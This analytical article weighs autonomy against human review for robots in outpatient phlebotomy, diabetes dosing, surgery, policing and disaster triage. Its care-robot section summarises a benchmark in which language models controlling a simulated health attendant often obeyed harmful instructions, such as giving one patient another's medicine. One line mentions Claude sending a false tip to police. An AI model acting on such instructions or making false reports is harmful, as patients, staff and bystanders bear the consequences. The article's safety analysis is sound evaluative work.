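Suppose a phlebotomist checked the ultrasound image before each puncture and stopped half of the punctures that would fail and 5% of those that would succeed. Suppose also that a failed puncture and a needless wait for a phlebotomist each count as a loss of 1. If the robot's success rate, p, is 94.5%, review prevents an expected loss of 0.055 × 0.5, or about 0.028 per patient, but causes an expected loss of 0.945 × 0.05, or about 0.047, before counting any delay from the review itself. Phlebotomists would probably stop fewer than half of the failures, since they usually find veins by sight and touch and few read ultrasound images.

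If a failed puncture were twice as bad as a wait, review would prevent a loss of 0.055 and have a slight advantage, though even a small loss from delay would cancel it. A clinic with many frail patients who bruise badly might therefore choose review. For most outpatients, supervision seems right, provided that the supervisor has enough time for it.

Whether one supervisor is enough depends on the number of machines. If three machines each take ten patients an hour, and loading, checking and cleaning take the supervisor 90 seconds per patient, this routine work fills 45 minutes of every hour. About 11% of patients will need a phlebotomist because Aletta found no vein or failed to draw blood. At five minutes each, those three or four patients take another 17 minutes, which gives the supervisor 62 minutes of work in an hour. She also can't catch a patient who faints at another machine while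 she is drawing blood by hand. A clinic that runs three machines per supervisor should therefore have a second phlebotomist for the patients whose blood Aletta can't draw.

The machine releases the needle automatically when a patient jerks an arm, so there is less need for the supervisor to respond quickly. A person still has to be nearby in case a patient faints. Albert reports that a planned study at Mayo Clinic will likely have one supervisor per machine, so its results would provide little evidence of how well one person can supervise three machines.

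### What the authorisation allows

The FDA's authorisation applies only under certain conditions, and each rules out something that a busy hospital might be tempted to do.

| Condition | Example of use outside it |
|---|---|
| Adults | Drawing blood from a 15-year-old |
| Outpatient settings | Moving the machine to a hospital ward |
| A supervisor trained in phlebotomy | Having a receptionist watch the machine |
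| No more than three machines per supervisor | Covering a colleague's machine as a fourth during lunch |

The supervisor must also confirm the order of the tubes and check afterwards that they are full enough, and a trained person cleans the machine between patients. Vitestro's commercial chief for North America told Albert that the current version may suit emergency departments. Patients there are more likely to be dehydrated, which makes veins harder to find, or too confused to keep still. Both are forms of distribution shift, so a hospital would need new evidence even if the regulator allowed the robot to be used there.

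US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Aletta came to market through the De Novo pathway, which the FDA uses for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market. The agency also set "special controls" that cover labelling, performance testing and clinical testing. The next company with a similar robot can use a simpler route called 510(k). It has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, as the FDA (2026) explains in an order on another device.

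The standard for competing robots depends largely on how strictly the FDA applies the word "equivalent". Two robots may use the same needle and kind of ultrasound but differ greatly in how accurately their software recognises veins. A hospital that buys the second brand should ask for that robot's own figures, including how many people it turned away. The data the FDA reviewed for Aletta are still unpublished, so outsiders can't yet see what a competitor has to match.

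Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a plan for future software changes and, if the agency accepts it, make those changes without a new application. This allows quick repairs, but the robot's behaviour can change while its authorisation stays the same. A hospital should ask Vitestro whether it has such a plan and arrange to be told about each change in advance.

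Aletta has carried the CE mark in Europe since 2024. An independent body there assesses all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Neither a CE mark nor an FDA authorisation shows that the machine is ready for a particular hospital, and nor does meeting the technical standards for robots.

### Devices that dose from a sensor reading

Insulin systems for people with diabetes have acted on sensor readings without human review for about a decade. The FDA approved the first system that adjusts a patient's background insulin automatically, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. A sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Software uses the readings to adjust a pump. Approving each dose is impossible because the readings are so frequent and many come while the patient is asleep. With most systems, the patient still reports meals.

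If the sensor reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin, and the patient's glucose can fall far enough to cause a seizure within hours. If it reads too low, as can happen when someone sleeps on the sensor, the pump withholds insulin and glucose rises, but harm develops more slowly. Withholding insulin is therefore the safer short-term fallback. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none for many hours can become dangerously ill, so the fallback needs a time limit and an alarm.

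Each automatic dose is small, which limits the harm from a single bad reading. But if the sensor keeps reading too high, all twelve doses in an hour would be too large, and nobody can remove insulin from the body. The patient can still eat sugar if an alarm or symptoms warn them in time.

For glucose sensors meant to work with automatic dosing, the FDA sets a separate accuracy requirement for each glucose range, as the defibrillator goals do for different heart rhythms. When the sensor reads below 70 milligrams per decilitre, more than 85% of readings must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the true value. Between 70 and 180, more than 70% must be within 15% of the true value, and above 180, more than 80% must be. The manufacturer must show each result at 95% confidence. In testing, the sensor may never report a value below 70 when the true value is above 180, or a value above 180 when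 the true value is below 70. These rules date from 2018. The FDA has since put another sensor, the Eversense AP, in the middle risk class with its own special controls.

The agency's 2023 guidance on "physiologic closed-loop control" extends this approach to other devices that adjust treatment based on a patient's measurements, such as machines that control anaesthesia or breathing. It advises manufacturers to analyse what a faulty reading would do, to define a fallback mode, and to consider whether clinicians will become complacent or lose track of the patient's condition.

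### Why surgery is harder

Aletta works on an arm at rest and looks for one kind of target. *Towards Next-Generation Healthcare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that inside the abdomen, blood and instruments block the view, the light changes, and organs deform when touched. The robot's own last movement can make its state estimate wrong.

Most surgical robots avoid this problem by leaving perception and decisions to a surgeon. Surgeons used the da Vinci system in 2.68 million procedures in 2024, directing its every movement (Nandi, 2026, *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*).

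The clearest exception is SRT-H, which a team led by Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University presented in 2025. It performed the clipping and cutting stages of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. One model takes in the camera images and generates short instructions in ordinary language, such as moving the left arm further to the right. A second model turns each instruction into movement. If a movement goes wrong, the first model can generate a correction.

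SRT-H completed the task on all eight organs. It corrected itself about six times per organ, for instance by trying again after a gripper missed the artery. No surgeon took over, but a person had to swap the robot's instruments when it signaled for a change.

The corrections are the most interesting result because they show a robot detecting some of its own errors. They help only when the robot can repeat a step, as with a missed grip, and can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. Human surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, so showing that a robot does no worse would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. Organs on a bench also don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

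In July 2026, humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs at the University of California San Diego. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes one operation by a humanoid with a surgeon assisting and another by two humanoids. Surgeons teleoperated the robots, so the operations show that a humanoid body can do the work in a living animal but provide no evidence that software can decide where to cut. SRT-H did make such decisions, but not in a living body. A vendor who cites both results may give the impression that a robot has made its own surgical decisions in a living body.

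Robots have done some surgical work on living tissue with more independence. In 2022, another Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, stitched together the intestines of living pigs. An operator chose among plans that the software proposed, then supervised the robot. In people, robots have milled bone for hip implants since the 1990s, following a plan that a surgeon makes from a scan. Bone is rigid, and the team fixes it in place, so the scan remains accurate while the robot cuts. This suggests asking of any surgical robot how long its information about the patient stays accurate after it starts to work.

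### Language models in charge of a care robot

Robots that help patients on wards and at home are mostly at an earlier stage. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots built on large general-purpose models. Most use the model for conversation, and few physically assist anyone. Few studies systematically report how the robots fail or what carers should do when a robot is uncertain. A hospital would need this information to plan its supervision.

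*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models, released up to April 2026, by having them control a simulated robot health attendant. The robot was in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and had 11 skills, such as picking up an object. The models received 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, including ignoring an emergency alarm, giving one patient another's medicine and blocking a nurse's way to a bed. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

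On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for those with downloadable weights. The models were worse at refusing plausible-sounding instructions, such as changing a device's settings, than openly destructive ones. Extra training on medical text did not significantly improve safety overall. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models.

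These rates may overstate the danger because one of the harmful instructions, to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately, is one a doctor might properly give. The model had no way to check who was speaking, so the sensible response would have been to ask. The tests also ran with extended reasoning turned off where possible, and newer models may do better. Among models with downloadable weights, size and release date were the main factors in how safely they behaved.

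In another respect, the test was too easy. Each model received a perfect written list of the people and objects in the room, and the simulation assumed that every skill worked. A real robot would first have to recognise the patients and medicines from camera images, and its perception errors would add to the bad decisions that the test measured. Even at the proprietary models' median of 23.7%, a robot would obey about 64 of the 270 harmful instructions at least in part, which is far too many for one that can reach a medicine trolley. Whatever model directs the robot, a hospital could limit the harm by giving it no skill that moves medicines or changes device settings.

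### Judging whether staff can recover from a mistake

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose that a robot's authority should depend on both its competence and how well people can recover from its failures. They ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and whether the harm has a limit. If an action fails these tests, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse to authorise it.

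This explains why a 94.5% success rate can be acceptable for Aletta but not for a robot that cuts bile ducts. When Aletta misses a vein, no blood flows, the machine stops, and the patient gets a bruise and a second attempt. If a robot cuts the wrong duct, the team may not notice for days, and the patient may need major surgery. Insulin systems fall in between, since a patient can treat an overdose with sugar, but only after noticing it.

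Liu and Liu turn the idea into a checklist called PACER-AI. They acknowledge that it still needs empirical testing, but it is specific enough to apply to Aletta.

| Element | Evidence for Aletta | Does it pass for outpatients? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reliability | 94.5% success after turning away 6.3% | Yes, for the kinds of patients in the trial |
| Action scope and physical limits | One needle, one area of the arm, a fixed sequence | Yes |
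| Clinical context and who has control | A trained supervisor for up to three machines | Only if the clinic's own drills show that the supervisor can respond in time |
| Evidence from real actions | 1,633 people punctured, with no control group | Yes for common problems, no for rare serious harm |
| Recovery, responsibility and records | Automatic needle release and only mild adverse events | Yes for recovery, while the hospital still has to settle responsibility and records |

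A hospital could reasonably start using Aletta on this evidence, with one supervisor per machine at first. It should record every patient the robot turns away and every failed puncture, and compare the results with those of its own phlebotomists.

A Perspective article in *npj Health Systems*, which Nandi describes, proposes six safety gates for healthcare robots built on general-purpose models, with checks throughout a robot's life. It requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs, and recommends testing whether misleading text, images and sound can trick the robot's model. Some of this matters less for Aletta, which takes no spoken orders, than for a robot that follows instructions on a ward.

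Security still matters for Aletta, but the clinical trial did not measure it. The trial's outcomes were successful punctures, damaged samples and adverse events, which would not show whether an intruder could alter the machine's settings. Vitestro also plans to connect Aletta to hospitals' laboratory computer systems, which should prevent some tube mix-ups but would give attackers another way in. A hospital should have the connection tested before switching it on.

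## Judging a police robot

Unlike Aletta, which draws blood from people who have sat down and offered an arm, a police robot may act on someone who never agreed to it and may have done nothing wrong. Anyone judging such a robot first needs to know whether a person or the robot's software starts each action.

### Who controls police robots now

| Robot | What moves it | Who decides what to do about a person |
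|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot | An officer with a remote control | The same officer |
| Patrol robot | Its own software | Security staff or police, after an alert |
| Robot dog | An operator, or software on a set route | Its operators |
| Drone sent to emergency calls | Increasingly its own software | A remote pilot and the officers on their way |

Human operators control bomb-disposal robots remotely. Police also use robots to talk to barricaded suspects and to enter dangerous places, as Har and Lauer (2022) report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*. Patrol robots carry no weapons, but they drive themselves among pedestrians, so their software already starts movements that can hurt someone. The manufacturer Knightscope leaves decisions about escalation to a supervisor, whom it calls "the accountable human in the loop".

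A robot can also use force without a weapon. McClurg (2025) reports in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* that Chinese police have introduced a 275-pound spherical robot that can pursue suspects at up to 22 miles per hour. If it had the warehouse robot's quarter-second delay and brakes three times as strong, it would need about 12.5 metres to stop from that speed. It would hit a bystander who stepped out five metres ahead, whether an officer or software was steering.

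Drones are spreading fastest. The digital-rights group EFF reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 US public safety agencies had the federal waivers needed to automate drone flights to emergencies, although not all had started a programme. Tucson, Arizona, launched a one-year pilot in December. In *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*, Cree (2026) writes that the drones should reach fires, serious crashes and swift-water rescues within two to three minutes and send crews live video.

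It is often unclear whether a person or a sensor starts a drone's flight. CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates police technology, distinguishes drones launched by an external sensor from those launched and operated by a remote pilot. DroneDJ (2026) reports that drones on a system made by Skydio can launch automatically when microphones detect a gunshot, which would be machine-initiated action. Skydio describes the alert as a marker on a screen that an authorised pilot evaluates before starting the response, which would be prior review. Skydio also advertises a drone in the air within 10 seconds of an emergency call, which leaves a pilot little time to evaluate anything. A police department should ask to see the launch setting and the log of operators' actions.

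With Flock Safety's system, a camera that reads the number plate of a stolen car sends its image and location to an operator, who can launch a drone with one click. This human step is a useful check only if the operator compares the plate in the image with the one on the list of stolen cars. That will be harder when one operator handles several drones and has less time for each launch. Skydio's chief executive told Lawrence (2026), in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, how agencies could expand without adding an operator for every drone.

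### What became of the patrol robots

The nonprofit newsroom Proof News found at least 21 US deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Proof News found them through contract holders and news reports, so the count may omit deployments that drew little attention, whether they succeeded or failed.

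| Place | What happened |
|---|---|
| Times Square subway station, New York | The pilot expired in 2024 and the city did not renew it |
| San Antonio airport | A one-month test found trouble with navigation, badge scanning and door alarms |
| Dublin, Ohio | The city ended a two-year pilot after less than 10 months |
| Salem, Oregon | A three-month pilot in a car park ended without further funding |

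Most of these programmes ended because the robots weren't useful enough or the money ran out, so the cancellations are weak evidence that the robots were dangerous. The Dublin robot identified no crimes and led to no arrests, but a quiet park may have few crimes to find. The clearest injury in the investigation happened in 2016, when a Knightscope robot rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a Californian shopping centre. The company said the robot had veered to avoid him and he had run backwards into it.

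Robot dogs have had a mixed reception. New York's police returned one in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance, but two stadiums used them during the 2026 World Cup. Knightscope, which makes security robots, has since bought a company that supplies human guards.

### Why most weapon alarms are false

Suppose a weapon detector scans a million views of people, 10 of whom are armed. It detects 99% of the armed people (its sensitivity) and ignores 99.9% of the others (its specificity).

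**True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9**

**False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000**

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is correct, although the detector classifies 99.9% of views correctly. Perfect sensitivity would hardly change this, because it would add only a tenth of a true alarm. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would cut the false alarms to 100, and about 1 alarm in 11 would then be correct.

The share of alarms that are correct depends just as much on where the police use the detector. If they run it only where a caller has reported a gun, and one person in ten there is armed, about 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct. That figure assumes the detector works as well at night or from a drone as it did in its tests, which the police would have to check.

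Even after human review, most of the alarms that reach the police can be false. If a reviewer stops 95% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the true ones, the police still receive about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones, so about five in six are false.

If only 1 alarm in 100 is correct, a robot meets the earlier formula's threshold for acting only if failing to respond to an armed person is at least about 100 times as bad as responding to a harmless one. That may be true when the response is turning a camera, but it is much less likely when the response frightens or injures people.

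| Response to each alarm | What 1,000 false alarms would cause | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | Brief extra surveillance of people who did nothing | No prior review |
| Send a drone | At ten minutes each, 167 hours of flights, often over homes | A person checks the image before launch |
| Send armed officers | Up to 1,000 armed confrontations | A person confirms the alarm, and a cancellation stops everyone |
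| Use force | Up to 1,000 people wrongly hurt | Never on the machine's reading |

Turning a camera or sending a drone can provide a better view for making the next decision. But the drone can make things worse if a frightened person runs from it. Even a correct gun alarm doesn't establish a threat, because the armed person may be a plainclothes officer or someone carrying a gun legally.

Detectors also miss weapons, sometimes because of what people do. Education Week (2026) reports that a student in Dallas walked through metal detectors at his school's entrance in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day. School police blamed human error. A year later, a classmate let another gunman into the same school through a locked side door. A detector's sensitivity on a test set doesn't measure the risk from doors it doesn't cover.

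### The Baltimore County alert

The best-documented recent failure of this kind involved an AI camera system, not a robot. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. An Omnilert system that searches footage from the county's school cameras for guns raised an alert about him, and police officers later pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

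Several people had reviewed the alert by then. Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its monitoring team looked at the image first, judged that it showed a gun and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times of the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the school system |
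| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a county police employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers with the authority to decide correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but this didn't stop the response. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. According to a state inspector general's report, described later in The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

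Under school rules, principals were supposed to contact the central safety office with any concerns. But the inspector general could not verify that administrators had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records. Schools in Charles County, also in Maryland, use the same system, but only the security team receives the alerts. The team's director told the newspaper that there had been no false positives and that principals are not security experts.

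The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police sat unread in a queue, but this alert went straight to people who could act on it. A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert and should appear on the image itself. The precinct should also have learned that the report came from a camera system and that reviewers had already rejected it. A drone with a ten-second veto window would have left before the reviewers finished. A robot with a working lock that kept it from moving until they decided would have stayed where it was, and could have done better than the people involved.

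The county's experience also confirms the base-rate problem. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. The share of correct alarms may differ slightly, since some of the other alerts may have shown toy guns. The detector probably raises no alert for far more than 99.9% of harmless views, since more than 7,000 cameras produced only thousands of alerts over two years. Most alerts are still false because guns in schools are so rare.

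### Robots against school shooters

McClurg and the evacuation researcher Alan Wagner tested a much more aggressive use of robots. They analysed data from 150 men, mostly in their twenties, who played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre. Each participant had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and staff as he could. In four of the five groups, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in his way.

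| Group (30 men each) | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot moves into the shooter's path | 32.1 |
| The same, with lights and a siren | 29.2 |
| Robot follows five metres behind, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Robot moves into the shooter's path, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most aggressive robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple tests). Most of that reduction came from the smoke. Once the robot released smoke, moving into the shooter's path instead of following him made no clear difference (p = 0.47 after correction). The study had no group with smoke and no robot, so smoke machines on the ceiling might achieve much of the same reduction. According to the paper, the group without a robot came from an earlier study, so comparisons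 with it are less reliable than the others.

The experiment assumed that someone had already told the robots there was a shooter, which is the hardest thing to establish, and that the school's cameras tracked his position correctly at every moment. The simulation had no sensor noise or real-world delays. In practice, a robot relying on a weapon detector might mistake a student with a bag of crisps, or an officer who has come to help, for the shooter, then block their path and fill the corridor with smoke.

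Participants were also in no danger, and they had no chance to learn how to evade or destroy the robots. An earlier study by the same researchers found that such volunteers resemble real school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. This suggests that the setting is realistic, but it doesn't show that real shooters would react to a robot in the same way. McClurg and Wagner list false alarms, deliberate misuse and obstruction of rescuers among the risks, and want to study whether smoke slows people trying to escape. The experiment supports further work on distraction after a person has confirmed an attack, but it doesn't support letting a robot decide who the attacker is.

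### Whether police robots should use force

Supporters of police robots point out that the robots keep officers out of danger. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites national figures showing that US public safety workers are injured more than four times as often as the average worker. It also cites a study of 18 local agencies that counted nearly 1,300 injuries in a year. These figures include every kind of injury, so they don't show how many a robot would have prevented.

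A robot can also give the police more time. An officer facing a man with a knife may shoot because she fears for her life. If a robot stands in the doorway instead, she can talk to the man, wait for him to tire or call a negotiator, and the worst he can do is damage the machine. This seems to me the best argument for police robots, though it supports sending them unarmed.

Once no officer is in danger, immediate force is hard to justify unless the suspect threatens somebody else. Distance may also make force easier to order, because the police don't have to face the consequences.

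The main objection to letting software decide is that it can't observe intent, such as whether a man holding a knife means to attack someone. The professionals whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed valued AI help with reviewing patrol video but still worried about false alarms.

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose half of the million views show people from one neighbourhood and half from another. If the detector's specificity is 99.95% for the first group and 99.85% for the second, the average is still 99.9%, but the second group gets about 750 of the 1,000 false alarms. Even a detector with equal error rates produces more false alarms for one group if the police point more cameras at it.

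Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes racial bias played a part in what happened to him. The inspector general found no bias in the alert and noted that the software doesn't use race. But such software can still make more mistakes with darker skin or poorer lighting, so only error rates measured separately for each group can settle the question. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

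It was hard to say who was responsible, even without a robot. Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended, and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Each may have been right about its own part, but police still handcuffed a teenager. If a robot had done it, there would have been one fewer person to question about the use of force.

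### Dallas, San Francisco and the current rules

In 2016, after a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and injured nine other people, police killed him by detonating explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. Har and Lauer describe this as the first time US police killed a suspect with a robot. A person made the decision to kill him. The officers already knew who and where he was, so the case provides no evidence that software could have identified or located him.

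In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and barred deadly force by robots while a committee reconsidered the policy. The dispute was about whether police should kill from a distance at all. A robot that chose its own target would raise that objection too, along with every objection about whether it perceives its surroundings correctly.

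The vote took place because a California law, AB 481, requires police to disclose military-style equipment and seek approval for its use. EFF explains that departments must give notice and adopt a policy before they acquire drones, and must report on their use every year. The law makes the decision public but leaves the limits on each robot largely to local policy.

US courts judge police force mainly under the Fourth Amendment. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that force must be reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene. That standard is awkward to apply to a teleoperated robot and barely applies to an autonomous one, because there may be no officer whose perspective a court could examine. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must also consider the events leading up to the use of force, which could let them examine an earlier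 decision to rely on a robot's reading.

Federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits it. The agency's drone waivers concern safety in the air, so holding one does not show that a police department's software can recognise a weapon.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring prior review. It already bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for narrow purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent threat to life. Once its postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, two qualified people will have to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt the police from this check where it would be disproportionate. The check applies only to identifying people, so an alarm about a gun would not trigger it.

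In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. The pledge doesn't bind other companies, or a police department that attaches a weapon to a robot it already owns.

A city therefore has to write most of the rules itself. Its policy can prohibit robots from using force based on sensor readings without human approval, and define force to include ramming, pinning and blocking someone's way out. It can also require a named person to approve each drone launch prompted by a sensor alert, and require the system to block the launch automatically if the alert is cancelled. The yearly report should give the number of false alarms and known misses for each neighbourhood, along with the number of times human reviewers rejected a proposed action. If reviewers rejected none, the city should test them with planted false alarms before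 it renews the contract.

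## Judging an emergency-response robot

The case for letting a robot act without prior review is strongest in emergencies, because the people who would review its readings are busy, out of reach or in danger. But smoke, darkness and confusion make those readings less reliable. Two recent competitions, one for finding casualties and one for fighting wildfires, tested how well machines perform in such conditions.

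### Too few people and poor conditions

After a plane crash or building collapse, two paramedics may face dozens of injured people. eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* quotes Kimberly Elenberg, whose Team Chiron builds rescue robots: "We simply do not have enough responders for mass-casualty incidents." If a medic has to stop treating one patient to check a robot's reading of another, care for both is delayed. The loss from delay is therefore large in the formula for the value of review.

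Sometimes no reviewer can be reached. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes a US government trial in Texas of a remotely driven robot dog and new radio networks. The programme's manager gave the example of a team deep inside a building where radio coverage is unreliable. A robot that needs approval cannot act once it loses contact, so the choice is between letting it act alone and having it do nothing. As before, acting is better when the probability that the action is needed exceeds A/(A + B). That threshold is often low in an emergency, but thick smoke can make a robot's reports too unreliable to raise the probability above it, as in the corridor example.

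Developers also have little suitable training data. Real disasters can't be studied like laboratory experiments, as Violante (2026) points out in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. Developers therefore rely heavily on staged disasters.

### Examining someone from a distance

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the largest staged test, the Triage Challenge, from 2023 to 2026. Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Teams sent drones and ground robots into mock disasters to find actors and mannequins and report their injuries.

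The scenes became harder each year. *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Pamplin, lists 9 to 18 motionless casualties in daylight for 2024. The 2025 scenes had 18 to 30 casualties, some of them walking, and added smoke and darkness. The plan for the 2026 final was up to 50 casualties, some completely hidden.

| What the robot estimates | How it can do so | What could mislead it |
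|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | A 3D camera, infrared camera or radar picks up movement of the chest | Shivering, a thick coat or the robot's own movement |
| Heart rate | A camera picks up tiny colour changes in the skin with each pulse | Poor light, covered skin or weak circulation |
| Bleeding and wounds | A trained model looks for them in colour, thermal and 3D images | Internal bleeding, dark clothing or wet ground |
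| Alertness | A loudspeaker asks questions and a language model interprets the reply | Noise, deafness or an unfamiliar language |

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, mounted a high-resolution camera on a robot dog's arm to measure the pulse. Fabbretti (2026), in *Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos ganan 1,5 millones*, reports that the team trained its injury models on more than 4,000 colour images and another 1,000 thermal and 3D images. That is a small collection to cover every kind of wound, clothing, posture and lighting a robot could encounter in a disaster.

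The staging also makes heart rate easier to measure by camera than it would be in a real disaster. DARPA checked the robots' estimates of heart and breathing rates against sensors strapped to the actors' chests, so it knew the true rates. But the actors were healthy, with normal blood flow in their skin. Someone who has lost a lot of blood has much less, which weakens the colour signal. The camera may therefore work worst on the patients who most need a medic, and a test on healthy volunteers can't measure how much accuracy is lost.

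### What the machines had to do alone

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) ban prior review of the robots' medical readings. Software must find each person, assess the injuries and assign a category without human help. Team members may not mark a casualty on an image, or even confirm or reject a category that the software proposes.

The autonomy requirement was less strict for movement. To qualify for the exercise with medics, a team had to have its machines operate autonomously for at least 60% of each earlier test run, and people could steer them for the rest. Every team also had to be able to take control in an emergency.

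The physical limits are much stricter. No machine may touch a casualty or clear rubble. Ground robots must stay at least two metres away, and drones at least one to ten metres away, depending on their weight. Hitting a casualty ends the run. Under these rules, the software can be wrong about a patient without directly injuring anyone, as long as it detects that somebody is there.

The last condition is hard to meet in smoke. The rules allow a ground robot to weigh 200 kilograms and travel at five metres per second. At that speed, with the same delay and brakes as the warehouse robot described earlier, it would have to detect a person from about 11 metres away to stop two metres short. If smoke cut the detection distance to four metres, its top safe speed would be about 2.1 metres per second.

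The rules also show that a robot's fallback state can depend on where it is operating. Many drones return to their launch point when they lose radio contact, but inside a building this makes a crash more likely. DARPA therefore advised teams to have small drones land where they are. The drone then stays on the ground until the run ends, so the team gives up part of its search to protect the people below.

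Even these courses were milder than a real disaster. They could include contained fire, smoke and loud noise, but not extreme heat, uncontrolled fire or hazardous materials, so a fire service can't infer from the results how a robot's sensors would work near a burning ceiling.

### The 2025 results

According to DARPA (2025), the second year's teams faced a crashed C-130 transport plane and a night ambush. DARPA's *Systems Competition* gives the points for each report:

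| Report | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty's location | +5 | 0 |
| Severe bleeding, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Breathing difficulty, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Each of three signs of alertness | +2 | −2 |
| Injury to each of four body regions | +1 | −1 |
| Heart rate, within 5 beats a minute | +1 | 0 |
| Breathing rate, within 3 breaths a minute | +1 | 0 |

Teams also earned up to three extra points for finding someone early. The penalties discouraged only some guessing. A robot that tossed a coin to decide whether a casualty was bleeding severely would gain one point on average, because half of its answers would earn four points and the other half would lose two. Teams also lost the same two points for reporting bleeding that wasn't there as for missing a bleed that could kill.

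The results page doesn't label the two runs by scenario, but it names the plane crash first and the ambush second. If the scores follow that order, the leading teams did as follows:

| Team | Plane crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
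| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

Two other teams, Robotika and TTT, scored 36 and 0. DART (Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage), from the research organisation Battelle (2025), won overall by almost 100 points, but it came fourth in the second run, with barely a third of its first-run score. UAS-DTU came sixth in the first run and finished one point behind first place in the second.

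The two courses may have offered different numbers of points, so a lower score doesn't prove that a team did worse at night. The change in ranking is more informative, because every team faced the same courses. A rescue service that chose a system for night work by total score would have picked the fourth-best at night. With only one run per scenario, luck or a single broken drone may also explain much of the difference.

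It is unclear how independently the machines worked in 2025. Full autonomy was required according to DARPA's page on the event, but "preferred" according to Pamplin's slides.

### The 2026 final with medics

The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes four separate tests: finding casualties within 15 minutes, sorting them within five, identifying injuries and measuring vital signs. In the first two, faster answers earned more points and false reports reduced the score.

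The best teams then worked with human medics. US Army medics had already worked with four teams in 2025, in what the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* calls the first test of its kind. In the final, the machines went in first and the medics followed about five minutes later. Each medic had a phone that showed where the casualties were, whether each case was urgent, and whether the software had detected severe bleeding or breathing difficulty.

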